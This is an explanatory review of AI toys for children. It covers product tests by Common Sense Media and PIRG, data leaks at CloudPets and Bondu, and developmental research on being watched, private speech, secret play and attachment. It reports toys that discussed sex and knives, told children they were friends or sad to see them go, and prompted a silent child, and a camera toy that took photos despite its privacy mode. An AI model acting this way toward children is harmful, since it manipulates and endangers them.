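Common Sense Media's testers asked the toys specific questions in structured sessions and played with them freely in others. The organisation also read privacy policies and examined parental controls. It used the companies' written transcripts for Grem and Bondu, and transcribed its own recordings for Miko 3, which doesn't provide any transcripts.

It then rated AI toys as a category against eight principles. It gave them an overall rating of "unacceptable" risk, and the same rating on six of the principles, including safety, effectiveness and support for human connection. It rated data use as "high" risk. Fairness was rated "moderate", partly because the toys usually recognised obvious stereotypes. These ratings are judgments, and another organisation could weigh the same observations differently.

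Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, and urges caution for those aged six to 12. Its testers used no account with a stated age below six, so the advice about younger children rests mainly on what developmental researchers say rather than on tests of these three toys. Those researchers say, for example, that children this young cannot reliably distinguish AI from people, which may be a sound basis for the advice.

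The assessment also compares two percentages that measure different things. It rated 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, while in a poll only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said a toy had said something inappropriate. It concluded that the actual rate was much higher than parents reported. However, the 27% is a share of replies, many of them to deliberately awkward questions, and the 4% is a share of families. Parents surely do miss things, and a third of them said they were unsure, but the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much they miss.

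Both organisations want to change what companies do. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that U.S. PIRG has used its toy tests in a petition asking the FTC to stop companies from selling children's data, and that other advocates cite such tests in calling for state bans. Campaigners have an incentive to choose the most alarming toys and quote the worst replies. But PIRG also published results that help the manufacturers, such as Grok's friendly goodbyes, which makes it more credible. Anyone can check its observations by buying the same toy, although the software may have changed by then.

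### The 2026 tests

PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Grok, the toy rocket that PIRG's researchers had complained about a year earlier, still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. So did the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet.

The Ropet also took photographs of a researcher unexpectedly, even in Minor Mode, which its maker claims prevents the toy from taking new ones. Testing one toy cannot establish how often Ropets take unwanted pictures, but a single photograph taken in Minor Mode is enough to refute the maker's claim. A parent who had switched on the mode and put the toy in a bedroom would have been relying on a protection that did not work.

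The most encouraging result in the 2026 tests was for Kumma, FoloToy's bear, which cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. In 2025 it had discussed sex in explicit detail and told researchers where to find knives. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales, and The National (2025) reported that the company made changes after an internal safety audit. This response suggests that FoloToy took PIRG's findings seriously, and the later result shows that a toy can become safer after a test of it is published.

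A company's promise to fix a toy is weak evidence that the toy has been fixed. Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny, said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review after PIRG tested the toy, but the bunny failed again in PIRG's 2026 tests. In those tests, the bunny and an AI panda also became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries a toy for five minutes may see it at its best. Belsky reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged.

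Kumma's conversations improved. In 2025 they were the worst of the three toys', even though its button already restricted listening more than the other toys' designs did. Controlling when a toy listens and improving what it says are separate engineering problems, so a buyer cannot judge one from the other.

### Leaks as tests of storage

Talking to a toy reveals little about how its maker stores the conversation. PIRG's researchers did find some warning signs with Kumma, FoloToy's talking bear, in 2025. They could find no policy on what data FoloToy collected or how long it kept them, and the bear started chatting before anyone had consented to data collection. Setup also required an unsecured wireless connection, which triggered a Windows warning that other people might be able to see the information. These findings don't prove that anyone obtained a child's words. Leaks provide more direct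 evidence, but usually only after harm has become possible.

CloudPets were plush animals that let parents and children exchange voice messages through a phone app. In February 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt disclosed that their maker, Spiral Toys, had left a customer database open to the internet without a password. It held details of more than 800,000 accounts and references to about 2.2 million voice recordings, which were stored on a server that also required no login. Intruders had already deleted the database and left ransom demands. People who noticed the problem had tried to warn the company but got no answer. Its chief executive denied that anyone had stolen recordings, but anyone with the right address could download one, so the denial was hard to credit without a full record of downloads.

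A child had to press a CloudPets animal's paw to record a message, which is the kind of trigger that PIRG later called the safest. The trigger did not protect the recordings once they had reached the server.

The Bondu exposure became public in late January 2026, about two weeks after Common Sense Media published its assessment. Two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that they could log in to the company's web portal with an ordinary Google account. The portal was meant for parents to check their children's conversations and for staff to monitor the product, but it did not check whether users were entitled to see the conversations. More than 50,000 chat transcripts were visible, along with children's names and birth dates and the names of family members.

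Bondu took the portal offline within minutes of hearing from the researchers and restored it the next day with proper authentication. It responded much better than Spiral Toys had nine years earlier. Bondu said it had found no evidence that anyone else had gained access, though outsiders can't check its access records. The weak point was the parent dashboard, which families may well have regarded as a safeguard.

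## Experiments: what a watcher or a background voice changes

The product tests included only adults, so they cannot show whether a device changes what a child does. Psychologists study this with controlled experiments, in which children do the same task with and without a watcher, or play with a television on and then off. An audience effect is a change in what people do because someone is watching them, or because they believe someone is. Most experiments on it use human watchers, but they are still relevant to a silent speaker in a bedroom because the watchers mostly just sat and looked.

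### Toddlers with a remote control

*Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation* (Botto, 2016) describes two experiments with toddlers at Emory University. Botto and her supervisor, Philippe Rochat, published a paper on this work in 2018. In the first experiment, 49 children aged 14 to 24 months sat on their mothers' laps in front of a remote-controlled toy robot that spun, beeped and flashed at the press of a button. The experimenter demonstrated the remote and put it within reach. For 30 seconds she watched the child with a neutral face, and for another 30 seconds she turned aside and pretended to read a magazine.

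Each child also took a mirror test, in which the experimenter secretly stuck a note to the child's forehead and checked whether the child reached for it when looking in a mirror. The 24 children who passed pressed the robot's button a third less often while the experimenter watched (5.39 times on average) than while she read (8.08 times), although pressing it broke no rule. The children who failed, who were generally younger, showed no such difference.

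The drop in play in the first experiment is the most troubling result in the research on watchers for anyone worried about play, but it may not be robust. The second experiment gave 51 toddlers two remotes. For 31 of them, the experimenter responded to one remote's effect with "Isn't that great?" and to the other's with "Oh no!" These toddlers used the approved remote more when she was watching and the disapproved one more when she was reading. The other 20 heard the same neutral comment about both remotes, and her attention made no reliable difference to how often they pressed either. The drop in play did not reappear in this group, even though its situation was the closest to the first experiment.

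Botto also changed the instructions in the second experiment. She told every child "Your turn!", because the first group might have been unsure what the staring woman wanted. Perhaps toddlers tend to do what a watching adult likes, and hold back only when they can't tell what that is.

The adult stayed in the room throughout the robot task, so the experiment compared an attentive person with an inattentive one. A silent speaker that shows no sign of paying attention may be more like the woman reading the magazine than the woman who stared.

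### Stickers, theft and what the watcher can see

By the age of five, children behave better in front of other children. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave children a sheet with spaces for five stickers but only four stickers to put on it. A fifth lay within reach, on a sheet meant for another child. The experimenter then left the room, leaving half the children alone and the others with an unfamiliar child of nearly six, who sat a metre and a half away listening to an audiobook and had been told not to talk. The children stole the sticker in 24% of trials when alone and 4% when the other child was there.

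A second group of children could keep a spare sticker or leave it for the next child. They left it in 11% of trials when alone and 28% when someone was with them. The stealing result was statistically significant by the usual threshold, and the helping result narrowly missed it. Engelmann and colleagues suggested that young children grasp a rule against stealing more easily than a norm of helping.

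The two effects were in fact almost equally large. Each task had 24 children with an observer and 24 without, which makes 576 possible pairs. The statistic that the researchers used, Mann-Whitney's $U$, counts the pairs in which the child with the observer stole more, with a tie counting as half. It came to 223.5, so the child without an observer stole more in

$$1 - \frac{223.5}{576} \approx 0.61$$

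of pairs, again counting ties as half. With no effect the figure would be 0.50. The same sum for helping gives 0.60, so there is little difference between the tasks to explain. A figure of 0.61 is also more modest than the drop from 24% to 4% might suggest. Most children evidently stole nothing in either condition, and an observer cannot improve the behaviour of a child who was not going to steal.

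Two cameras filmed every trial, including those in which the child was "alone". The experiment had no condition without cameras, so it could not measure their effect, and the children may not have noticed them. But the cameras clearly did not have the full effect of a watcher, because adding another child still changed what happened.

Five-year-olds also take account of what a watcher can find out. In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012), 32 five-year-olds chose whether a classmate would get one sticker or four. The chooser's own share was the same either way. A screen hid half the choosers and their options from the classmate. The stickers were sometimes in clear containers and sometimes in opaque ones.

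When the classmate could see everything, the children picked the generous option 67% of the time. This fell to 30% with opaque containers and no screen, although the classmate still sat opposite, and to 30% with the screen and clear containers. With both the screen and opaque containers, it was 14%. The classmate was also the recipient, so some children may have been generous to avoid seeing the classmate's disappointment. Leimgruber and colleagues also acknowledged that calling the task a game with points may have made the children competitive.

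Even so, the result with opaque containers suggests that being in the room isn't enough to make someone an audience. A toy on a shelf would be an audience only if the child believed it could detect what she was doing, which depends on what children know about recording.

### Watchers who never react

A silent device doesn't react to what children do, so it matters whether they behave well to get a reaction. In *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015) thought that five-year-olds do. They asked 42 children at a Japanese kindergarten to divide ten chocolates between themselves and a classmate. Each child did this on three days, once with a man watching, once alone in front of a drawing of staring eyes on a monitor, and once alone in front of a picture of flowers.

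The man's presence increased sharing by 0.59 standard deviations compared with the flowers, a medium-sized effect. The eyes produced a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the man's effect may have come from the procedure, because the children put their chocolates on open trays in front of him and in sealed envelopes when they were alone.

Only five of the 41 children tested passed a test of reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. Fujii and colleagues concluded that children this young hope for praise or fear a scolding, but do not yet care about reputation. If so, a device that never responds should have little influence on them. But the observers in the sticker experiment did not respond either, and had no authority to punish anyone.

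An audience may affect children's behaviour even when it is not in the room. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Piazza, Bering and Ingram in which six-year-olds behaved better with an imaginary person present than when unobserved. *Being honest won't pay* (2025) refers to research in which preschoolers changed their behaviour while alone because they knew that others were assessing them. Their situation is closer to that of a child who knows that a parent will read a transcript in the evening.

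Pictures of eyes have often failed to make people act as if they were being watched. In *Early Reputation Management*, Kelsey, Grossmann and Vaish (2018) gave three- and five-year-olds a box of erasers that they could share with the next child, with a photograph of either eyes or flowers inside the lid. Of the 32 children who saw eyes, 23 shared at least one eraser, compared with 25 of the 32 who saw flowers.

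The researchers then tried again with 84 three-year-olds, who first had a short lesson about eyes, mouths or flowers and played a matching game with pictures of them. In the eyes group, 71% of the children shared a sticker, compared with 57% in the mouths group and 36% in the flowers group. Kelsey and colleagues inferred that children have to engage with the eyes before the eyes affect them.

That may be so, but unusually few children in the second experiment's flowers group shared. In the first experiment, 63% of the three-year-olds who saw flowers shared, not far below the 71% who shared after seeing eyes in the second. The comparison is rough because the first experiment used erasers and the second used stickers, but some of the gap in the second may be due to chance in the control group. The average number of stickers given did not differ reliably between the groups.

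### A robot as the audience

In *A robot is watching me!* (2023), Okumura, Hattori and colleagues tested whether a machine could be an audience. They gave 112 Japanese five-year-olds ten stickers each to divide between themselves and an absent child. The children were split into four groups of 28. One group first met a robot that talked and gestured with them. Another met a robot that played back programmed speech and movements at intervals, whatever the child did. A third met a robot that did not move, and the last group had no robot. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT, where the researchers worked, described the procedure in *Interaction with Robots Found to Promote Prosocial Behavior in Five-Year-Olds* (2025).

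Children shared more stickers only in front of the robot that had interacted with them. Those facing the other two robots shared about as much as children with no robot. Speech and movement were therefore not enough to increase sharing, and the robot had to have responded to the child first.

Children's answers to the researchers' questions about the robots help explain the result. They rated the interactive robot and the one with programmed speech about equally on whether it could see and whether it was smart, but they were more likely to believe that the interactive robot could feel happy or sad. So a five-year-old may not mind that a machine sees her unless she also thinks it has feelings about what it sees.

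A friendly conversation with the robot might make children generous whether or not anyone is watching afterwards. The design can't rule this out, because no group chatted with the robot and then divided the stickers out of its sight. A follow-up study could let the robot talk to every child, then turn it away from half of them, like the experimenter with the magazine in Botto's study.

Other experiments give reason to doubt that a robot's gaze alone affects children much. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi et al., 2026) tested whether children work out what someone likes from where they look. In an example from ScienceBlog's *Young Children Can Read Human Eyes for Hidden Desires*, a three-year-old sees an adult glance at a bowl of strawberries and gathers that the adult wants them. Children did not infer preferences in this way from the gaze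 of a humanoid robot with eyes and a turning head.

Younger children show a similar gap. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched videos of a person or a robot acting on an object. The person's gaze directed the infants' attention to the object more than the robot's did.

These findings fit with the sticker experiment, since they concern where a robot looks, not whether it has befriended the child. They suggest that conversation does more than eyes to make children act as if a machine is watching them. If so, children are more likely to act this way around an AI toy that chats with them every day than around a speaker that plays music, even when both are silent.

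NTT, which is developing a robot that recommends picture books, presents its result as encouraging for robots that help children learn. More sharing is a good outcome, but a child who cares what a robot feels may also find it hard to leave one that says it is sad, as Miko 3 did in PIRG's tests.

### A television nobody is watching

A device can also affect a child by making noise that has nothing to do with her. In 2008 Schmidt and colleagues let children aged 12, 24 and 36 months play with toys in a room with a television, which showed a game show for adults for half the session and was off for the other half. The children only glanced at the screen. But while it was on, they spent less time playing with toys on their own and had shorter spells of focused attention, according to the summary in *Longitudinal Links Between Media Use and Focused Attention Through Toddlerhood* (2020).

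The same children played with the television on and off, so differences between families cannot explain the result. Such differences may explain some of the longer-term findings in the same summary, which link heavy background television in infancy with weaker self-control and planning at age four. Parents who leave the television on all day may differ from other parents in many ways that also affect their children.

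Parents and children also interact less, and less well, when the television is on, according to *Effects of screen exposure on young children’s cognitive development* (2022), a research review. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to reduce background television for young children, partly because it interferes with play.

These findings apply to a speaker that plays a parent's podcast for hours, and perhaps to a device that speaks without being asked, but not to a speaker that stays silent. A game show isn't addressed to anyone in the room, whereas Bondu's follow-up messages are addressed to a child who has stopped answering. A message that asks a toddler something is probably harder for her to ignore than a game show, though it is also much shorter.

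### Electronic toys and parents' talk

Sosa (2016), in *Association of the Type of Toy Used During Play With the Quantity and Quality of Parent-Infant Communication*, measured how toys that make noise affect conversation between parents and infants. Twenty-six parents played at home with their infants, aged 10 to 16 months, in 15-minute sessions with electronic toys, traditional toys and books. A small recorder in the child's pocket captured their speech, according to New America's *When It Comes to Infant Language Development*.

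Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with electronic toys, 56 with traditional toys and 67 with books, according to Kveller's *New Study Proves What Most Parents Already Know About Electronic Toys*. Over one session, the difference between the two kinds of toy comes to

$$(56 - 40) \times 15 = 240$$

words, or 29% of what the infant would have heard with traditional toys. Compared with books, the shortfall is about 400 words. With only 26 pairs these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for electronic toys runs from 33 to 46 words a minute, which puts the first shortfall anywhere between about 150 and 340 words, even if the figure for traditional toys is exactly right. Parent and infant also took turns less often with electronic toys, about once every 37 seconds.

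If an infant played with electronic toys for an hour a day, the same rates would mean 960 fewer words daily. That assumes the parent would otherwise have played blocks with her. If the parent would have been cooking dinner in another room, the infant would miss few or no words because of the electronic toy.

Sosa guessed that parents held back because the toy was already responding to the baby, in effect "letting the toys talk for them". *Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* (2022) found that children, both autistic children and others of the same age, also talked less and used fewer different words with electronic toys than with traditional ones. The toys' songs and animal sounds often interrupted what the children were trying to say.

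Those toys could not hold a conversation. An AI toy can wait for a child's answer and reply to it, so it might well get the child to talk more than a singing plastic farm does. But it may not leave room for the parent, because a toy that answers every question gives a tired parent a better excuse not to join in.

### From the laboratory to the bedroom

Suppose a five-year-old is playing alone beside a smart speaker that has been silent since breakfast. The speaker will change her behavior only if she remembers it is there, believes it can pick up what she is doing, and cares what it, or someone who hears from it, will think. The experiments with human watchers made most of these conditions easy to meet, because the watcher sat in plain view and the task began within minutes.

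Any of these conditions can fail at home. A child who thinks the speaker isn't listening until someone says "Alexa" is in much the same position as the children with the opaque containers. A child who has never had a real conversation with it may treat it like the robot with programmed speech. A hidden microphone should have no audience effect until the child finds out about it, however much it records. A light that shows the microphone is on may therefore reduce the risk to her privacy while increasing the effect on her behaviour.

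The tasks also limit what these experiments can show about children playing alone. When watched, children moved towards the approved behaviour in sharing and stealing tasks, which many parents would welcome. But there is no approved behaviour for much of what a child does alone, such as talking to herself, telling a bear a secret or making a doll do something horrible. Counting stickers cannot show whether she would stop doing these things if she were watched. The test closest to free play was the one with toddlers and a single remote, and its result did not hold up well.

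Children might also get used to a silent device, and a speaker that has been on the same shelf for a year may no longer influence them. Each of these experiments lasted minutes, or at most a few short sessions, so they measured the effect of a new watcher. Among adults, Sparks and Barclay reported in 2013 that images of eyes increase generosity "but not for long".

Familiarity does not always remove an effect, though. Most of the toddlers in the television experiment had presumably grown up with a television at home, but it still distracted them, perhaps because the sound kept changing. An AI toy could also renew its effect each time it spoke. If a machine becomes an audience by responding, a toy that joins in uninvited once a day regularly reminds the child that it is listening.

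A researcher could test this by leaving the same toy with families for two months, switched on for one month and without batteries for the other, and making sure each child knew which was which. Comparing the child's play in the first and last weeks of each month would show whether any effect faded. But someone would have to record the play, which would put another silent device in the room.

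## Observation: what children do when they think nobody is watching

To study unobserved play, researchers usually let the child believe that no adult is watching or listening while they observe. Their findings therefore concern play that children believe is unobserved. Martin and Haroldson (1975) ran what they called a "Private Condition", in which each of ten children played alone in a playroom for ten minutes at a time. Adults in the next room watched through a one-way mirror, listened through an amplifier and taped every session.

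A child who thinks she is alone will presumably play as if she were, so observing her without her knowledge should distort the findings less than one might expect. But such findings cannot show how children play when they suspect that something in the room is listening, as a child might once she understands what her smart speaker does.

Other researchers watch openly, for example by taking notes in a classroom, or ask children afterwards about their private play. Both methods capture only what children are willing to show or tell a researcher.

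### Private speech

Private speech is what young children say to themselves while they play or solve problems. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described it in the 1920s and called it egocentric speech. He took it as a sign that young children cannot yet adapt what they say to a listener. He thought it did nothing for the child and died out as she learned to see things from other people's point of view.

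In *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1934) thought that private speech, or talking aloud to oneself, helps a child a great deal. On his account, a child first uses language with other people, as when her father tells her to try the corner pieces of a puzzle first. Later she gives herself the same instruction aloud, and eventually she does it silently, in what Vygotsky called inner speech. He compared the fading of private speech to a child who stops counting on her fingers but still counts.

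The two theories lead to opposite predictions about how much a child talks to herself when she is alone. If private speech comes from a lack of social skill, she should use it more alone than in company. If it develops out of conversation and she cannot yet fully separate it from talking to others, she should use it less.

Vygotsky ran three series of experiments to decide between them. In the first, he put children among others who were deaf or spoke a different language, so they could not imagine anyone understood them. In most cases private speech disappeared, and in the rest its share of the child's talk fell by a factor of eight on average. In the second, he seated children with strangers, in a corner, or alone, and the share fell by a factor of six. In the third, he put them far from others in a large hall, drowned out their voices with an orchestra or other loud noise, or told them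 to whisper, and the share fell by a factor of 5.4.

*Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), reports that later research has supported much of this account. Private speech typically appears at two or three, is common between three and eight, and peaks at around five. These ages are only a rough guide. *Private speech*, a 2026 paper that compares children with a language model, found good support for the shift from loud to silent self-talk but little for fixed ages at which it starts or stops.

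Children also talk to themselves more when a task is hard. Duncan and Pratt (1997) listed four earlier studies that support this, and found that children also do it more on new tasks than on familiar ones. This doesn't prove that the talk helps, since a struggling child might mutter out of frustration. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe an experiment that gives stronger evidence. Children solved a puzzle that involved moving rings between poles, either normally, while tapping a foot, or while doing a speaking task that kept them from talking to themselves. Only the speaking task made them worse at the puzzle. The effect was largest in children who normally talked to themselves the most, but only when the experimenters had told them to plan ahead.

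A toy that answers private speech would therefore tend to interrupt at the hardest point of a task. The child might not mind the interruption. Goudena (1987) proposed in *The Social Nature of Private Speech of Preschoolers During Problem Solving* that such talk is partly an indirect appeal to a helpful person nearby. But if the toy supplies the next step each time, it does the work that, on Vygotsky's account, the child was learning to do for herself.

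### Company and self-talk

The evidence on how other people's presence affects private speech is mixed. In another experiment in Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review, three- and four-year-olds attempted an unfamiliar sorting task. When someone else was in the room, they commented aloud on their actions more often, as Vygotsky would have expected, but the amount of mumbled or unfinished talk did not change significantly.

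Classroom observations seem to show the opposite. In *Age-related changes in preschool children's systematic use of private speech*, Winsler, Carlton and Barry (2000) made 2,752 observations of 28 three- and four-year-olds over a semester. The children were most likely to talk to themselves when alone, less likely with other children, and least likely with a teacher. In *Private Speech*, a Michigan State University thesis, Dickie found that children generally used more private speech with peers than with their mothers, although the effect depended on age.

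These results may conflict less than they appear to. A child who is "alone" in a preschool classroom still has other people within earshot, unlike the children Vygotsky isolated. Teachers also tend to talk to a nearby child, who then answers instead of muttering. Perhaps children talk to themselves most freely near people who could understand them but leave them alone.

If so, a listening device will not necessarily make a child go quiet. A girl who thinks her toy understands her may talk to herself more when it is there, which would give its maker more to record. If she thinks of it as furniture, its presence may make no difference. She might well go quiet if she expected it to repeat her words to her mother, but none of these studies included a listener who reported to anyone.

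A microphone near a four-year-old can pick up some of her thinking because she does it aloud, whereas a ten-year-old does most of hers in silence. But the recording may be misleading. Vygotsky found that private speech becomes harder for others to understand between three and seven, because children leave out whatever they already know they are talking about. "Not him, he goes under" makes sense to a girl moving toy animals, but a parent reading it in a transcript would have to guess who is going under what, and any software estimate of her mood based on it would also be a guess.

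Children also use private speech to pretend, to rehearse conversations and to handle their feelings. In *Individual differences in children's private speech* (2013), a study of 148 five-year-olds in free play, those with imaginary companions were more likely to whisper or mutter to themselves. This half-audible speech, which a device is most likely to mishear, may therefore include some of children's most imaginative talk.

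### Dens and secrets

Children also look for places where adults cannot see them. In *Children's special places*, Sobel (2002) examined the forts, dens and bush houses of middle childhood, where children control a small world of their own and escape adult rules. Sobel told the parenting site Momfidence that it used to be best for adults to "mostly stay out of the way".

Younger children hide closer to home. *Making secret hiding places* (Wenger, Kantartzis and colleagues, 2023) collects children's accounts of hiding in closets, under blankets and behind couches. In these places they daydream, break rules, seek comfort when upset, and tell secrets to friends, pets and even shoes. Two boys on a Swiss playground, aged nine and eleven, said, "We hide so that we are alone, and the adults don't follow us."

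Only five small studies met the criteria for the review. Wenger and colleagues added material from seven studies of playgrounds and from their own interviews, in which five of 32 children had talked about hiding places. This evidence is enough to show that hiding matters to some children and why they like it, but not that children without a hiding place grow up worse off, because nobody compared the two groups. Researchers also learned about many of the places from tours led by children, who chose which places to share, so the evidence leaves out the places they would never show anyone.

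*Childhood's Secrets* (van Manen and Levering, 1996) argues that secrecy is good for children. In this account, a child who keeps a secret discovers that she has an inner life others cannot see, and from this develops a sense of self, responsibility and autonomy. Secrets also make intimacy possible, presumably because confiding in someone means something only if the child could have kept the secret. The argument is plausible, but it rests on recollections from unnamed people, and the book does not explain how they were collected. It also leaves out the secrets children keep about abuse, which give adults their strongest reason to want a toy that reports what it hears.

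Few children get complete privacy. At preschool, where an adult is nearly always watching, they learn to be "hidden in plain sight", according to *The private play places of childhood*. The title of Moore's (2015) study of secret places at a preschool, *The teacher doesn't know what it is, but she knows where we are*, describes a workable arrangement in which the adult knows the child is safe and the child keeps the meaning of the game private. A toy that sends transcripts to a parent breaks this arrangement by revealing the game, while a watch that shares only the child's location comes closer to preserving it.

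Secrecy and sharing can also overlap. The criminologist Mareile Kaufmann interviewed children about surveillance, and in the University of Oslo's *Shhh* one of them explains that a secret written in a diary is "a little bit shared". A child might also tell a toy a secret to share it a little, but with an AI toy she would share it with more people than she meant to.

Some children would happily take a device into their den. One ten-year-old interviewed by Wenger and colleagues wanted a television in his for gaming.

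### The independent-activity hypothesis

*Decline in Independent Activity as a Cause of Decline in Children's Mental Well-being* (Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund, 2023) argues that a primary cause of the rise in mental disorders among the young is the decades-long decline in children's opportunities to play, roam and do other things without direct adult oversight. By the end, the article softens this to "a cause, possibly a major cause".

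The historical evidence is that children's independence declined while their anxiety and suicide rates rose. In England, 86% of parents of primary-school children let them walk home from school alone in 1971, 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. In the United States, the share of children who walked or cycled to school fell from 47.7% in 1969 to 12.7% in 2009. About 85% of American children in the late 1980s were more anxious than the average child in 1956. The suicide rate among Americans under 15 rose 3.5-fold between 1950 and 2005, and another 2.4-fold by 2020.

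A great deal else changed over those decades, and the timing does not fit especially well. The two increases in the suicide rate correspond to average annual growth of

$$3.5^{1/55} - 1 \approx 2.3\% \quad \text{and} \quad 2.4^{1/15} - 1 \approx 6.0\%.$$

The rise was more than twice as fast after 2005 as before, but English children had lost most of their freedom to walk home by 1990. If American children lost theirs at about the same time, something else probably contributed to the later rise, or the harm took a long time to build up.

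The correlational studies compare children living at the same time. One study in Zurich in the early 1990s compared five-year-olds who could play outside unsupervised with others in economically similar neighbourhoods who couldn't because of traffic. Those who could spent about twice as long outside, had over twice as many friends, and had better movement and social skills. In 20 parks in Durham, North Carolina, children with no adult caregiver obviously present were far more likely to be playing vigorously, even after the researchers adjusted for age and group size. Other studies link free time in early childhood with better self-regulation two years later.

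Any of these links could run partly the other way, because parents give more freedom to children who are already confident. Gray and colleagues concede this, but argue that it would be hard to explain most of the findings that way and that their case is strong because so many kinds of study agree. This is a fair reply to criticism of a single study, but a weaker one if the studies share a flaw. For example, cautious parents with anxious children could produce several of these correlations at once.

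Experiments avoid that problem, but Gray and colleagues cite few. In the most relevant one, some young children chose whether to do an activity and did it with no adult nearby, while others had no choice and did it with an adult present. The first group smiled more and were more engaged. Since the experimenters changed two things at once, the choice may have made the children happier, rather than the adult's absence. The experiment also measured enjoyment during one session, which is very different from measuring mental disorders.

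Gray and colleagues also discuss rival explanations. They accept that pressure at school causes distress, and they point to reviews that found only small average links between digital technology and well-being. The article discloses that Gray sits on the board of Let Grow, a nonprofit that promotes children's independence. I think the evidence makes a reasonable case that independent play is good for children, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline in mental health comes from losing it.

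Applying the hypothesis to an always-on device requires a further inference. The Zurich researcher gave four reasons why trips to the park did not make up for playing in the neighbourhood: parents soon wanted to go home, they restrained risky play, the park had no regular group of playmates, and it had fewer things to play with. A silent speaker causes none of these problems. A camera might help if it made a nervous parent willing to let two children play in the garden by themselves, but it would hinder their play if the parent used its loudspeaker to tell them to get down from the tree.

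### Winnicott on being alone

In his 1958 essay "The Capacity to Be Alone", the British paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott argued that a child needs someone nearby before she can benefit from being alone. He distinguished this capacity from being physically alone, since a prisoner in solitary confinement may lack it and suffer terribly. According to the summary in *The Maturational Processes and the Facilitating Environment, Winnicott (1965)* (2023), a child develops it through "being alone, as an infant and small child, in the presence of mother".

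Suppose a baby is lying on a rug while her mother folds laundry. The mother reliably responds when the baby cries, but right now she wants nothing from her. The baby can stare at the light or kick without having to react to anyone, and so begins to discover what Winnicott called "his own personal life". After many such hours, the child carries a sense of her mother's reliability with her and can later play contentedly in an empty room.

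Winnicott based this theory on clinical work and did not test it experimentally, but it suggests why how someone is present may matter more than whether they are present. In Botto's robot experiment, the woman reading a magazine was closer to the mother Winnicott described than the woman who stared.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Capacity to be alone*, readers are often too quick to assume that the other person in Winnicott's account is simply the mother. It could presumably be a father or a grandparent. A device in that role would have to be dependably present, make no demands, and respond when the child needed it. Bondu, a plush dinosaur, fails the second condition because it kept prompting a silent tester. A speaker that waits for its wake word meets that condition, but only because nobody has called it. Winnicott's mother is quiet because she has noticed that the baby is content,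 and she would notice if that changed. A nursery camera that recognises crying can alert a parent, but the baby is alone until the parent arrives.

Even a quiet and responsive device might be unsuitable if it keeps records. The mother's presence is undemanding partly because little follows from what the child does in front of her. A log lets someone else review the same half hour, perhaps a parent that evening or an employee of the manufacturer, and that person may want an explanation of something the child did when nobody seemed to want anything.

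Mothers also remember what their babies do, and many film them, but a mother was in the room at the time, forgets most of an afternoon, and can decide to let something pass. The people who open a device's log may know nothing else about the child. I think a log cannot spoil a baby's experience of being alone, because she has no idea what a log is. The difficulty begins when she is old enough to realise that the toy repeats things, and a device that kept nothing would avoid this problem.

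### Private play beside a device

No published study appears to have measured children's private speech or secret play near an always-on device. The closest is by Bochicchio and colleagues (2022), who compared the private speech of 29 five-year-olds during play with physical and digital materials. Those children were playing with the digital materials, whereas an always-on device sits in the room while children do something else. Field studies of smart speakers have examined the questions children ask the device, which are not private speech.

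An experiment on private speech would be feasible. Each child could work alone on a hard puzzle on several days, sometimes with no toy in the room, sometimes with a toy that she knew was off, and sometimes with the same toy switched on and silent. A hidden recorder would run every time. As long as the child did not know about it, any consistent difference between the days would come from the toy. The researchers would need her parents' permission and should tell her about the recorder afterwards.

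Secret play would be harder to study, because a researcher cannot assign a child a secret place and watch the child there. Interviewers could still ask children whether they take a talking toy into their den and, if so, whether they switch it off first.

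## Attachment: how children relate to devices that talk

A child who takes a talking toy into her den may simply be fond of it, as children are of many objects, including blankets. A talking device adds things that people usually get only from one another, such as answers, a memory of yesterday's conversation and a claim to like the child back.

### Features that invite a bond

Quick replies probably matter most in how children relate to devices that talk. In the Japanese sticker experiment, children were more likely to think a robot had feelings if it had responded to them.

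Common Sense Media lists other features that build on the replies: remembering earlier conversations, using the child's name often, showing excitement or concern about what she is doing, and responding with apparent empathy. The toys also declare affection outright. When a tester brought up overuse with Bondu, a plush dinosaur, it replied, "I'm real as your friend". When another confessed a crush on Miko 3, the robot described itself blushing and hiding.

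Common Sense Media regards these features as deliberate attempts to keep children engaged. Memory and the use of names are certainly deliberate, because developers had to build them. The declarations of affection may come as much from the underlying language models, which tend to go along with whatever a user proposes. In the organisation's poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to serve as a companion and 56% explicitly did not.

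Children might well ask for an AI toy. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 American children aged seven to nine design AI versions of their own toys. One child imagined a guitar that would play when someone was sad. Of 71 designs, 48 gave the toy a warm or happy personality, and the children rarely mentioned intelligence. The word banks on the worksheets may have steered them towards "kind" and "friendly". Even so, the designs contrast with the poll, in which 70% of parents called help with learning extremely or very important.

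### Measuring a bond

In developmental psychology, attachment is the tie that makes a frightened or hurt child seek out a particular person, which is a narrower meaning than fondness. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby used the word in this sense. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth tested attachment by having a mother leave her infant twice in an unfamiliar room and watching what the infant did when she came back. By this standard, a child is attached to a toy if she goes to it for comfort when she is upset and no other toy will do.

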